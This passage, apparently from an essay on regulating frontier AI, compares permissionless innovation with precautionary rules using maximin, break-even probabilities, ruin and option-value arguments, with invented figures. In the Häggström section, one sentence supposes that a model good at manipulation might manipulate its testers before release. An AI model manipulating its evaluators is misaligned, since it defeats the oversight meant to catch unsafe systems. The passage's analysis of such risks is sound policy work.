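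In *does permissionless innovation even mean anything* (2017), Thierer concedes that the precautionary principle has many versions and is not always as rigid as its critics suggest. He objects instead that it doesn't specify when to take precautions or how to weigh the trade-offs. This objection is much closer to Sunstein's view, and it is harder to reconcile with the claim that precaution reliably produces stasis.

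### The exception for catastrophes

Readers of the first edition most often asked Thierer when precaution does make sense, so he added a section to answer them. He writes that permissionless innovation should remain the norm in the vast majority of cases, but that a threat of "tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic harm" could require at least a light version of the precautionary principle. His examples are uranium and bazookas. He also finds caution easier to defend for human cloning and genetic experiments, because they may alter what it means to be human.

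Thierer makes an exception for harm that is irreversible and catastrophic. A government that waits for evidence of actual harm in these cases will act too late, so he must accept a well-supported prediction as enough reason to act, which he does not accept elsewhere. Someone who believes that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe can therefore agree with his whole framework and still favour a mandate.

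But the conditions are strict, because the passage appears to require all of them together and a table adds that the harm should be "highly probable". A 1 in 100 chance of an accident that kills 10 million people means 100,000 expected deaths, yet few people would call it highly probable. Requiring immediate harm also excludes dangers that build up over several years. Even when a case meets the conditions, Thierer wants a cost-benefit analysis, which could show that precaution isn't worthwhile.

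In a footnote, Thierer quotes the political scientist Giandomenico Majone, who would allow precaution in more cases than Thierer does. Majone gives the precautionary principle a legitimate but limited role where irreversible damage is imminent "and/or" where scientists know too little about causes to agree. On Majone's wording, ignorance can be a reason for precaution, whereas Thierer's table requires a risk to be highly probable, which no one can judge without knowing a good deal about it.

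Thierer later loosened the wording of the 2016 passage. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* would reserve the most extreme controls for harms that are highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic "or" directly threatening to life and limb. Taken literally, the "or" makes any one of these conditions sufficient, which he almost certainly doesn't mean, since the exception would then cover cars and kitchen knives. But he no longer seems to require every condition. He applies the test to autonomous weapons, for which he calls the precautionary principle "the right default", and says that some police uses of algorithmic profiling may already meet it, although profiling is not a catastrophe in the 2016 sense.

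### From specialised programs to frontier AI

In the 2017 paper, an early application of the framework to AI, Thierer and colleagues compared AI with the internet of the early 1990s and recommended patience. Many of the proposals they opposed were about discrimination. A White House report had called for programmers to design fairness into data systems from the start. They replied that constantly requiring innovators to get permission from several regulators could delay technologies that might reduce inequality.

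The paper argues that policymakers should appreciate how poorly people forecast technology, but it also predicts that most AI in use over the next few decades will probably remain "weak", meaning highly specialised. A program for trading shares, for example, could not also plan a route through traffic. Six years later Thierer responded to an open letter that asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which could handle a wide range of unrelated tasks. The mistaken prediction supports the paper's warning about forecasts, but it also weakens the case for patience, because a trading program can do only a few kinds of damage, while a general-purpose model can fail or be misused in many fields at once.

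By 2022 Thierer was arguing that most AI is nothing like a hand grenade, because algorithmic failures are usually mundane. He also argued that rules soon become outdated because programmers change their systems all the time. He cites a Deloitte survey which found that 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated. Frequent changes to models are a practical difficulty for the example mandate, because if a developer's evidence covers one version, the regulator has to decide which later changes need a new application.

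In the 2023 study, published by the R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington, Thierer considers a proposal for "unlawfulness by default", under which developers would have to show that their technology is not harmful before using it. He says this would greatly limit innovation. He also disputes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that people cannot use trial and error to deal with existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival.

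Thierer does not show that trial and error would work for such risks. He argues that it doesn't follow that precaution should be the default, and gives several reasons:

- Stopping technological development would require a halt to inventive activity almost everywhere, which Bostrom himself thinks unrealistic.
- Enforcing global limits might take mass surveillance, and a worldwide police state would be a catastrophe too.
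- Governments would not comply. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and immediately began a large secret programme to make them.
- New technology is often the best protection against existing dangers, so blocking it creates risks of its own.

The first two are strong objections to a worldwide ban, but a single country could adopt the example mandate without monitoring every laboratory in the world. The third applies in part, since developers in other countries could continue their work. How much that matters depends on whether the dangerous models would come from them or from the companies the law covers. The fourth repeats Wildavsky's point and requires comparing the two risks, but the study makes no numerical estimate of them.

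Thierer's exception is also difficult to apply to a general-purpose model. He writes it for particular uses, most clearly autonomous weapons, but stresses that the same computing systems that translate languages can also produce destabilising disinformation. He therefore wants to restrict the harmful use and leave the underlying technology alone. That works if someone can detect and stop the use in time. If they can't, the government may only be able to intervene effectively before release, which would restrict the good uses along with the bad ones.

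In the 2023 study, Thierer says only that some precautionary regulation "may be required" even for autonomous weapons. He doubts that a global ban would work and argues that the United States must keep the same capabilities as its adversaries.

### Privately owned nuclear weapons

In *Radical Optionality* (2026), the legal scholars Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock agree with much of Thierer's history. They think overregulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people kept breathing pollution from other energy sources. But they point out that hardly anyone would let private individuals buy as many nuclear weapons as they liked, and a transformative AI system might have comparable military uses. They conclude that support for leaving AI to the market usually depends, at least tacitly, on doubting that AI will become that powerful.

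The example of privately owned nuclear weapons is a weaker objection to Thierer's general rule than it looks. He already accepts restrictions on uranium and on weapons much less destructive than nuclear ones, so he could put private nuclear weapons under his exception without changing his position. The example is more useful for showing how two people could accept both the default and the exception but still disagree about a mandate, because one expects frontier AI to resemble the internet and the other expects it to resemble nuclear fission.

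Winter and Bullock also oppose a licensing system that would allow only AI systems already proven safe. They call the strongest form of the precautionary principle "simply bad policy" because it ignores the harm that regulation may do. They note that nuclear weapons unquestionably exist, while transformative AI is still a possibility, and that writing detailed rules for nuclear weapons before anyone was developing them would probably have been foolish. They want governments to spend heavily on expertise, access to information and flexible legal powers, but to place very few burdens on companies for now.

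Thierer's condition that harm be immediate poses a problem because recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and drafting workable powers take years. A government that begins only when a catastrophe is close may meet every condition of his exception and still have no agency able to act on it. Thierer could support much of this preparation without giving up his default of permissionless innovation, since hiring experts does not stop anyone from innovating. But someone would still have to decide when to use the new powers, and on what evidence.

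## Choosing when probabilities are unknown: the worst-case rule and its critics

A government may have good reasons to fear a catastrophe from frontier AI without being able to say how likely one is. In that case, it cannot compare the expected costs and benefits of a mandate. The best-known decision rule that needs no probabilities is maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

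In a 2006 article, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrated maximin with a choice between two options. Option A leads to either receiving $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either receiving $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. B is the maximin choice because its worst outcome, the slap, is better than being shot. The example is convincing only when the odds are unknown. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, notes that A might be the better choice if people knew that A almost always paid the $100 and that B almost always led to the slap.

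### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

Gardiner took his argument from the political philosopher John Rawls, who had used maximin to defend his principles of justice. Rawls called it an unusual rule and thought it plausible under three conditions:

- The chooser cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely unsure of them.
- The chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
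- The rejected options could lead to outcomes that one can hardly accept.

According to Rawls, the conditions work best in combination, and the ideal case for maximin meets all of them to the highest degree.

Under Gardiner's "Rawlsian core precautionary principle", society should take precautions against the worst case when a decision meets Rawls's conditions. Gardiner also requires the threat to be credible, so that people can't justify a precaution with any disaster they imagine. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster writes that everyone working on the precautionary principle seems to accept this requirement. The requirement is hard to apply because, as Sunstein points out in a footnote, calling an outcome unrealistic is already a claim about its probability. A regulator has to know that the chance of a catastrophe is more than trivial without knowing how much more.

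Gardiner thought that climate change and genetically modified crops could both meet the conditions. He argued that the cost of stabilising emissions was large but reportedly manageable for the world economy. That stretches Rawls's condition about gains, since people can care a great deal about a cost they can manage. Sunstein now considers the example of modified crops badly out of date, which is a warning to anyone deciding which threats from a new technology are credible. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that Gardiner's principle fails to match people's intuitions even in the standard environmental cases.

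Gardiner's principle, like the version Steel limits to catastrophes, usually avoids the paralysis argument, but it applies to far fewer decisions than the strong precautionary principle.

### Sunstein's exception for catastrophes

Sunstein began moving toward Gardiner's position soon after he published the paralysis argument. In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, a chapter of his book *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2005) proposed an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. He wrote that regulators facing such risks might do best to follow maximin.

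A year later, Sunstein defended a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, which he also discussed in the book *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007). *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006) gives three reasons for it: (1) people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses; (2) politicians may delay a precaution without justification when its costs are immediate and its benefits come much later; and (3) risk differs from uncertainty. Only the third reason calls for a new decision rule. The first two suggest that governments will do too little even by the standards of ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

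Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls maximin "a terrible idea" for most regulation because it is likely to reduce well-being, but lists four situations in which it is attractive. In two of them, the worst case is so bad or so probable that conventional cost-benefit analysis might also recommend eliminating it. Another involves "fat tails", where a very bad outcome is more probable than a merely bad one. The last is Knightian uncertainty. Sunstein (2021), in *Averting Catastrophe*, argues that maximin may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst case would be disastrous.

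None of this required him to withdraw the paralysis argument, which he had aimed at a principle that any plausible risk could trigger.

### Four objections to maximin

Sunstein's 2024 essay repeatedly uses AI as an example. He asks whether the chance that AI will produce horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and sees no sound basis for an answer. He also distrusts the inference that AI will do no horrific harm because earlier technologies did none. The economist John Maynard Keynes thought that people treat the present as a much better guide to the future than experience justifies, and that such habits are liable to collapse when people know very little. Thierer's comparison of AI with the early internet is open to the same criticism.

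Sunstein answers four objections to using maximin in such cases. The first, which he finds weakest, is that the argument for maximin is trivial, because a society that could remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe for $1 obviously should. He largely agrees, but says real precautions rarely cost so little. Eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would also mean giving up "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. Anyone who wants to use maximin for AI therefore has to drop Rawls's condition that the chooser cares little about gains.

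Many economists think that only a person with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin. Suppose one option offers a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a 0.0001% chance of a terrible outcome, while another offers a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin picks the second, which seems absurd. Sunstein replies that the odds in this example are known, while he is defending maximin for cases where they are not. He concedes that the objection has some force under "bounded uncertainty", where people know only the range in which a probability lies. If the chance of disaster is between 0.02% and 0.05%, a rule that requires eliminating it whatever the sacrifice is probably too cautious.

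Milton Friedman and other economists denied that Knightian uncertainty exists, since people's choices can be read as if they had assigned a probability to every event. Sunstein answers that one could infer probabilities in the same way from his two Labradors' decisions about traffic and strangers. Probabilities inferred from behaviour don't show how likely an event was. This is a good reply about evidence, but it doesn't free regulators from the problem, because anyone who adopts an expensive mandate to prevent a catastrophe is acting as if the risk were high enough to justify the expense, even if no one states a probability.

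Sunstein gives most weight to the objection that complete uncertainty is rare. Regulators can often use past frequencies, and where they can't, they may still be able to put a risk between 1% and 5%. He accepts the objection but adds that "exotic cases do arise" and that society is living with some of them now. He presents AI only as a possible example.

### How bad the worst case is, and what avoiding it costs

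Sunstein thinks that whether to follow maximin should depend largely on how bad the worst case is compared with other bad outcomes, and on what society loses by avoiding it. Regulators can often judge both without any probabilities, as long as they can say roughly how much worse one outcome is than another.

Suppose a new technology would at best produce $2 billion a year in net benefits and at worst lose $10 million. Maximin would require a ban, because a ban loses nothing. But if society can easily bear a loss of $10 million, Sunstein sees good reason to allow the technology. With different figures, a ban could be attractive. Weighing gains against losses in this way works less well when the outcomes are hard to compare, as the deaths from a pandemic and the cost of controlling it may be.

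Following maximin for every hazard could also ruin a society. Sunstein imagines a society facing 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and a similar number of lesser dangers, some with a 90% chance of happening. After paying to remove a single catastrophe, it might have no money left to prevent an extremely bad and almost certain event. He suggests a compromise based on experiments about distributing income, in which most people chose to maximise average income as long as nobody fell below a decent minimum. A government could similarly guard against especially bad outcomes and otherwise aim for the greatest benefit.

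He concludes that maximin makes most sense when it avoids a much worse outcome, the options do not differ hugely in their possible gains, and following it causes no extremely significant losses. He has no rule for the hardest cases and describes the end of his essay as a "(mildly desperate) request for help". But if the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he considers strong protective measures reasonable, including for AI. If society then takes too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it". That remark fits poorly with the rest of the essay, where he warns that precautions may harm people's health and reduce their income.

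### Does society care little about the gains from AI?

If the danger is credible, a catastrophe from frontier AI meets Rawls's condition about unacceptable outcomes and may also meet his condition about unknown probabilities. The condition about gains is harder to meet, because Rawls was describing someone who could be sure of an acceptable minimum and cared little about anything beyond it. A patient with an incurable cancer has no acceptable minimum and would care very much about losing a treatment that AI might help to find.

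How much people would lose depends on the restriction, though. A permanent ban on new frontier models would forfeit all their benefits, while the example mandate would forfeit only the benefits lost during delays and those of models that were never approved. If approval took a few months and existing models stayed on the market, the loss might be manageable in Gardiner's looser sense. If no developer could meet the standard, the mandate would work as a ban and would clearly fail Rawls's condition. Maximin therefore does little to help advocates answer the complaint that a mandate is effectively a ban.

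### The example mandate without probabilities

A table of outcomes shows a further difficulty. Suppose, as before, that a catastrophe would kill 10 million people, a loss of $100 trillion at $10 million per death. Suppose also that the mandate costs $50 billion a year, including the benefits people lose while models wait for approval. Both figures are invented. Measured against prompt release of safe models, the outcomes for one year are:

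| | All models are safe | The mandate would stop a catastrophe | The mandate would miss a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mandate | 0 | −$100 trillion | −$100 trillion |
| Mandate | −$50 billion | −$50 billion | −$100.05 trillion |

If the mandate were certain to work, the last column would disappear and the mandate would be the maximin choice, because its worst outcome would be a loss of $50 billion. But a regulator could approve a dangerous model by mistake, or the catastrophe could come from a country that the law didn't reach. The mandate's worst case is therefore a catastrophe plus the $50 billion cost, which is worse than a catastrophe alone. The maximin choice is then to have no mandate, even if a mandate would stop 99 catastrophes out of 100.

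This happens because maximin ignores probabilities, so it doesn't count a lower chance of disaster as a benefit of a precaution. Minimax regret avoids the problem by measuring how far each result falls short of the best result in the same column, a shortfall called regret. The largest regret is $99.95 trillion without the mandate and $50 billion with it, so the rule favours the mandate. But it would favour the mandate at any cost below $50 trillion, however unlikely the catastrophe was.

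Asking Sunstein's two questions leads to a more sensible answer. The loss from the catastrophe would be 2,000 times the cost of the mandate, which is a strong argument for precaution if the mandate has a reasonable chance of working and does cost $50 billion. If the mandate cost several trillion dollars, the argument would be much weaker, and the regulator would want to know how likely the catastrophe was.

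### How likely a catastrophe has to be

A regulator can sometimes decide knowing only the ranges of possible costs and benefits. Sunstein's example is a cybersecurity regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits of $150 million to $5 billion. It should go ahead, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. By the same reasoning, a government should not ban a technology that costs society $500 million and brings benefits of $600 million to $500 billion. He calls this break-even analysis and admits that it fails in some cases, such as when both costs and benefits could be anywhere from zero to $900 billion. The ranges for frontier AI overlap in this way.

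The regulator can then work backwards to find how likely a catastrophe would have to be each year, without the mandate, for the mandate to be worthwhile. This break-even probability is *C* / (*r* × *L*), where *C* is the mandate's yearly cost, *r* is the share of the risk it removes and *L* is the loss from a catastrophe. If the mandate removes half the risk and the other figures stay the same, it breaks even at 1 in 1,000.

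| Yearly chance of a catastrophe (*p*) | Expected loss prevented | Net result of the mandate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $500 million | −$49.5 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $5 billion | −$45 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $50 billion | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | $500 billion | +$450 billion |
| 1 in 10 | $5 trillion | +$4.95 trillion |

Two people who are equally cautious and accept every other number in this calculation can still disagree about the mandate if one puts the yearly risk at 1 in 10,000 and the other at 1 in 100. Published estimates of AI risk differ by at least that much, so agreeing on a decision rule is unlikely to end the disagreement.

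The rule can still settle some cases where the probability is known only within a range. If everyone agreed that the yearly risk was between 1% and 5%, the mandate would be worthwhile throughout the range and nobody would need a more precise figure. If the range ran from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, it would include the break-even point, so the calculation would not settle the matter and the decision might depend on who bears the burden of proof.

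People may also disagree about the other terms. If the regulator's tests were so poor that the mandate removed only 1% of the risk, the break-even probability would rise to 5% a year. The estimate of costs matters as much. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so if a year's delay held back medicines that would have saved 1% of them, 600,000 more people would die, a loss valued at about $6 trillion. With half the risk removed, the mandate's expected benefits would then exceed its costs only if the yearly chance of a catastrophe were above about 12%.

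Larger estimates of the loss make a mandate easier to justify. Valuing the lives of 8 billion people at $10 million each puts the loss from human extinction at $80,000 trillion. A mandate that cost $50 billion and halved the risk would break even if the yearly chance of extinction were 1 in 800,000. Someone who considers extinction extremely unlikely could therefore still find the mandate worthwhile, which worries critics of such calculations.

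### Pascal's mugging

In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. The victim hardly believes the promise, but the stranger can keep raising the reward until even a tiny chance of receiving it is worth more than the wallet. Someone who always maximises expected value would then hand the wallet over.

In *Rules for Robots*, James Broughel, an economist at the free-market think tank the Competitive Enterprise Institute, thinks that advocates of AI regulation sometimes argue like the stranger. He warns that if any cost is worth bearing to reduce even the remotest chance of human extinction, nobody can debate the policy on its merits, and society could go bankrupt "chasing phantom risks".

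The danger is real once the calculation includes everyone who might ever live. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury as *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the minister Andrew Leigh mentions an estimate of a billion billion future people for every person who has lived so far. About 100 billion people have lived, which implies 10<sup>29</sup> future lives. If each life is valued at $10 million, the break-even rule implies that humanity should give up its entire output for a year to halve an extinction risk of 1 in 10<sup>21</sup>. Hardly anyone could distinguish such a risk from zero, or know that a policy had halved it.

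Advocates of AI regulation do not need numbers like these. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, agree that an argument from the distant future goes too far, since it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today, and that democratic governments cannot use it. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports doing more to prevent catastrophes. Leigh reports that some versions of a model by the economist Jones justify spending 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI's existential risk even if future generations count for nothing. In Jones's baseline version, in which people care only about themselves, the figure is above 8%. These results depend on the assumed level of danger and on how well the spending works, and they do not show that a mandate is the best use of the money.

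Acting on a small probability can be reasonable and is not always a case of Pascal's mugging. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* points out that people routinely insure against, or try to prevent, risks of about one in a million. Regulators also act reasonably when they set a very low limit on the risk of core damage in nuclear reactors.

A high risk of catastrophe does not fully answer Broughel, however. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, argues that what matters is the chance that a particular action will avert the disaster. In the break-even rule, this chance is *p* × *r*. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 10 but a mandate removed only a billionth of it, the mandate would have a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing a catastrophe each year. Advocates therefore have to show both that the danger is serious and that the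 mandate would work.

Broughel makes a similar demand in his own remedy. He would set the cost-benefit calculation aside and ask regulators to show empirically that the problem exists and to prove that their solution will achieve its aim. If they can, he thinks society may have legitimate reasons to spend heavily on the risk. Both requirements are reasonable, but nobody can demonstrate a catastrophe empirically before it happens. The evidence would have to concern something earlier, such as a model's ability to help a novice make a pathogen. Broughel himself would consider legal restrictions on access reasonable if certain AI software were likely to make dangerous pathogens easily accessible.

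Much like Thierer, he reserves the strictest controls for harms that are devastating, irreversible and "fairly likely". A harm with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, the level at which the example mandate breaks even, would normally not be likely enough to qualify.

Broughel's argument for a default has a different weakness. He compares prevention, by which he means top-down regulation, with resilience, which relies on markets and greater wealth. A table in his report covers eight scenarios that differ in whether human-level AI is feasible, how dangerous it is and what a solution would cost. Resilience is the better choice in four of them and either approach might be better in the rest, so he concludes that resilience should be the default. But this count doesn't measure how likely each scenario is or how much is at stake in it. The eight include an existential risk that society could remove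 cheaply and AI that does no harm.

### Extraordinary benefits in the same calculation

The forgone benefits can also be unlikely but enormous. A frontier model might help researchers cure most cancers. Rowell (2020), in *Regulating Best-Case Scenarios*, calls such outcomes wonders and treats them as the counterpart of catastrophes. Sunstein calls them miracles and thinks they are a reason to be cautious about regulating new technologies.

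Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance each year of a miracle worth $100 trillion, and the mandate would reduce that chance by a tenth. The expected loss is $100 billion, which raises the total cost of the mandate from $50 billion to $150 billion and the break-even probability from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. An opponent could keep increasing the size of the miracle until release seemed worth any risk, which would be Pascal's mugging in the other direction.

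Taking a technology's benefits into account does not necessarily favour releasing it. Leigh describes a model by Growiec and Prettner (2025) in which transformative AI could lead to anything from explosive growth to human extinction. Under some assumptions, a typical person in the model would prefer that nobody develop it. Leigh compares such a technology to a bridge that halves everyone's journey but has a tiny chance of collapsing with everyone on it.

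If the catastrophe and the miracle were equally large and equally likely, and the mandate had no other drawbacks, it would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of the catastrophe more than the chance of the miracle. A mandate that blocked models at random would not do this, but one based on good safety tests might do it easily. Timing also matters, because a delayed cure can still arrive later, whereas extinction is permanent.

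## Irreversible harm, repeated risk and the value of waiting

Thierer's case for trial and error assumes that people will survive an error and be able to correct it. Advocates of precaution reply that a few errors are final, since nobody would be left to learn from human extinction or sue over it. Unlike maximin, this reply relies on probabilities, because even a small risk adds up when society accepts it repeatedly.

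### The ruin argument

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, borrow the idea of ruin from gambling and insurance. A gambler who has lost everything cannot place another bet, however good the odds. Similarly, a species that has died out cannot recover, and neither can a society that suffers total and irreversible loss.

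Under Taleb and colleagues' version of the precautionary principle, nobody should take an action with a suspected risk of severe public harm without scientific near-certainty that it is safe, and whoever proposes the action bears the burden of proof. This strict principle covers few cases, because the harm must be systemic, meaning that it can spread through connected systems, and must threaten irreversible ruin. They would severely restrict genetically modified crops, but consider the harm from nuclear energy comparatively limited and better understood. By the same test, a frontier model might be more like the crops, because people can copy it and every copy would share any fault in the original.

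If each exposure carries a probability *p* of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* exposures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Applied to releases of frontier models, with invented risks, the formula gives these chances of survival:

| Releases | Risk of 1 in 100 each | Risk of 1 in 10,000 each | Risk of 1 in 100,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 50 | 61% | 99.5% | 99.95% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% | 99.9% |
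| 500 | 0.7% | 95% | 99.5% |

A 1% risk may look tolerable for one valuable product, but after 50 such products the chance of survival is only about 60%.

The formula holds only if the risk is the same at every release and each release is independent of the others. Neither is likely to be true of AI. If developers halved the risk with each new model, the total would stay below 2% however many they released. If the 1% reflected doubt about a single question, such as whether any model of this kind could escape human control, the first release might settle it, in which case the chance of surviving all 50 would be 99%. But more capable models may be more dangerous, which would make the chance lower than 60%.

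Taleb and colleagues conclude that a society which keeps taking such risks is certain to be ruined eventually, so it should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable. But ruin isn't certain if the risk shrinks fast enough, and even a constant risk can take a long time to cause it. At 1 in 100,000 per release, ruin becomes more likely than not only after about 69,000 releases. This supports a strict limit on the risk of each release more than it supports a ban. To keep the total risk of 50 releases below 1%, a legislature would have to limit each one's risk to about 1 in 5,000, which is less strict than the example mandate's limit of 1 in 100,000.

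Taleb and colleagues have another argument, which would rule out any such limit. They measure harm by how much is destroyed and for how long, so permanent destruction counts as infinite. Any nonzero probability multiplied by an infinite loss is infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it. But if blocking a model also carries some chance of ruin, perhaps because the model would have helped to contain an engineered pandemic, both choices are infinitely bad and the calculation cannot rank them, which leads back to the paralysis Sunstein described. Taleb and colleagues answer that some risks are practically zero, since the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations a day for 3 billion years. That record is weak evidence about engineered pandemics. Treating extinction as a very large but finite loss avoids the problem and still makes small risks matter.

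Their argument about evidence is more convincing. Someone who waits for proof of ruin will get it too late to prevent the ruin, and a long quiet period can mislead. Financial data from the 1980s onwards looked stable until the crash of 2008. Similarly, a series of harmless AI releases would be weak evidence that a much more capable model is safe.

But the absence of evidence doesn't make every story of ruin credible. The Parrott Lab at the University of Georgia objects that the ruin argument against genetically modified crops ignores biological realities. The lab says genes from a modified crop would have to make other crops so desirable that farmers everywhere planted the same one, and a new disease would then have to destroy the world's food supply. People who apply the ruin argument to AI also have to defend an account of how a model's release could lead to a catastrophe, which the formula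 (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> does not provide.

### Häggström on risking everything

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) asks readers to imagine riding in a taxi with their two closest relatives. A bridge starts to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, and Häggström compares the offer with OpenAI's then-upcoming decision about releasing GPT-5.

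He lists three differences between the taxi and AI: nobody knows the probability that an AI model will cause a catastrophe, far more is at stake, and the taxi driver at least asks for permission. He thinks all three strengthen the duty of restraint. The difference in stakes is less one-sided than he suggests, because the benefits of AI are also much larger than five minutes saved. A taxi taking a dying passenger to hospital would be a fairer comparison, though most people would still want to know the odds before jumping.

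Häggström would not object to releasing GPT-5 if its probability of ending civilisation were 10<sup>−30</sup>. At one in a million, the expected loss is 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people. He takes that very seriously, but he won't call the release wrong on that calculation alone, because it multiplies a very small probability by a very large loss. He considers this close to Pascal's Wager, the argument for betting on God's existence, and decision theorists still dispute whether such reasoning is valid.

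The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. Häggström does not state his own Faust parameter, but he puts current risks well into double-digit percentages. He concedes that others may dispute this estimate, but he wants developers to demonstrate before deployment that the risk is small.

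That is close to the example mandate, which would not fully satisfy him because it applies only at release. Developers have to run a model internally before then to test it, and a model that is good at manipulation might manipulate the testers.

Häggström also thinks companies need the public's consent. He accepts that giving every person a veto, as medical ethics does for patients, would prohibit almost any large project, so he asks instead for democratic consent from a well-informed electorate. A mandate would go some way towards this, since a legislature, rather than companies, would choose the acceptable risk for everyone.

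### Option value

Waiting can be worthwhile even when the possible loss is much smaller than extinction. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied when to allow building on wilderness. Preserving the land leaves the option to build on it later, while building destroys the wilderness permanently. If people expect to learn more about what the land is worth, preserving it has an additional benefit, called option value. Building now may then be a mistake even if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. The economist Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year.

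Sunstein built an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle on this idea. When regulators are uncertain about the likelihood or timing of an irreversible loss, they should be willing to pay to keep their options open. The amount they should pay is the option value, so the principle does not justify unlimited precaution.

Suppose that releasing a model now yields 100 if it is safe and −1,000 if it is unsafe, and that it has a 5% chance of being unsafe. The expected value of releasing it now is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45. Waiting a year reduces the gain from a safe model to 90 but gives testers a chance *q* of catching an unsafe one. If they catch it, the developer withholds it, which yields zero. If testers never reject a safe model, the expected value of waiting is 0.95 × 90 − 0.05 × 1,000 × (1 − *q*) = 35.5 + 50*q*.

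| Chance of catching an unsafe model (*q*) | Expected value of waiting | Difference from releasing now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5 | −9.5 |
| 0.19 | 45 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 60.5 | +15.5 |
| 1 | 85.5 | +40.5 |

Delay has an expected loss of 9.5 whether or not anyone learns anything, so waiting is better only if people learn enough from it to outweigh that loss. This requires *q* to be greater than 0.19.

This result depends on the harm being irreversible. If the developer could recall an unsafe model quickly and limit the loss to 100, releasing now would be worth 90 and waiting would be worth at most 85.5. Even a perfect test would not justify the delay in that case, and Thierer's preference for correcting harms afterwards would be right.

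False alarms make waiting less attractive. If the tests also permanently rejected 10% of safe models, *q* would have to exceed 0.36 for waiting to be better than releasing immediately. A regulator that rejected every model would catch all the unsafe ones, but the result would be zero, compared with 45 from releasing immediately.

### How much a delay can teach

Some dangers become clearer with time, as researchers study an AI model or develop better tests. Others appear only when people use the model, which was Wildavsky's reason for preferring trial and error. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by waiting and learning by doing in one economic model. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and it cannot scale it back later. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it may care too little about harm to others or gain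 too much from success.

They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee from an adaptive speed limit, which caps the technology's scale in each period and changes as evidence arrives. The regulator doesn't need to know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants. If the firm expands more slowly than the cap allows, it does so because it sees value in waiting to see whether bad news arrives, and society benefits from that wait too.

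A regulator could approximate such a limit by releasing a model first to a few supervised users, then to more. The example mandate would allow much less learning from use. But Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator sets the limit by working out what it would do if it controlled the technology itself, starting from a probability that the technology is harmful. Speed limits therefore do not remove the problem of Knightian uncertainty.

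Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks how productive safety research has to be for a delay to help. Gan distinguishes between the danger of keeping a model in use, which accumulates every month, and the danger of moving to a stronger one, which depends on how far capability advances. A delay that produces no safety knowledge leaves the danger of each advance unchanged and adds months of exposure to the models already in use, so in Gan's framework it makes a catastrophe more likely.

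Gan illustrates this using judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, about the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of human control. A regulator promises to keep that risk below about 1% a month and to delay development by no more than a year, so that a rival cannot catch up. Even with all computing power devoted to safety research, the laboratory would need at least 17.2 months to learn enough to meet the risk limit. It has at most 30 months, including the year's delay, so the regulator cannot keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

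One workable policy is to put all computing power into safety research first and then follow the original development path. Because computing power keeps growing, the laboratory then needs a smaller share of it for development than it would have without the delay, and can use the rest for safety. At the lowest productivity for which this policy keeps both promises, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

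That would be worthwhile if the inputs were right, but nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. The 75% starting risk is also a judgement, and a much lower figure would make the same sacrifice harder to justify. Gan's results are more useful for showing what a regulator would need to know before promising both safety and a short delay.

### Delay can be irreversible too

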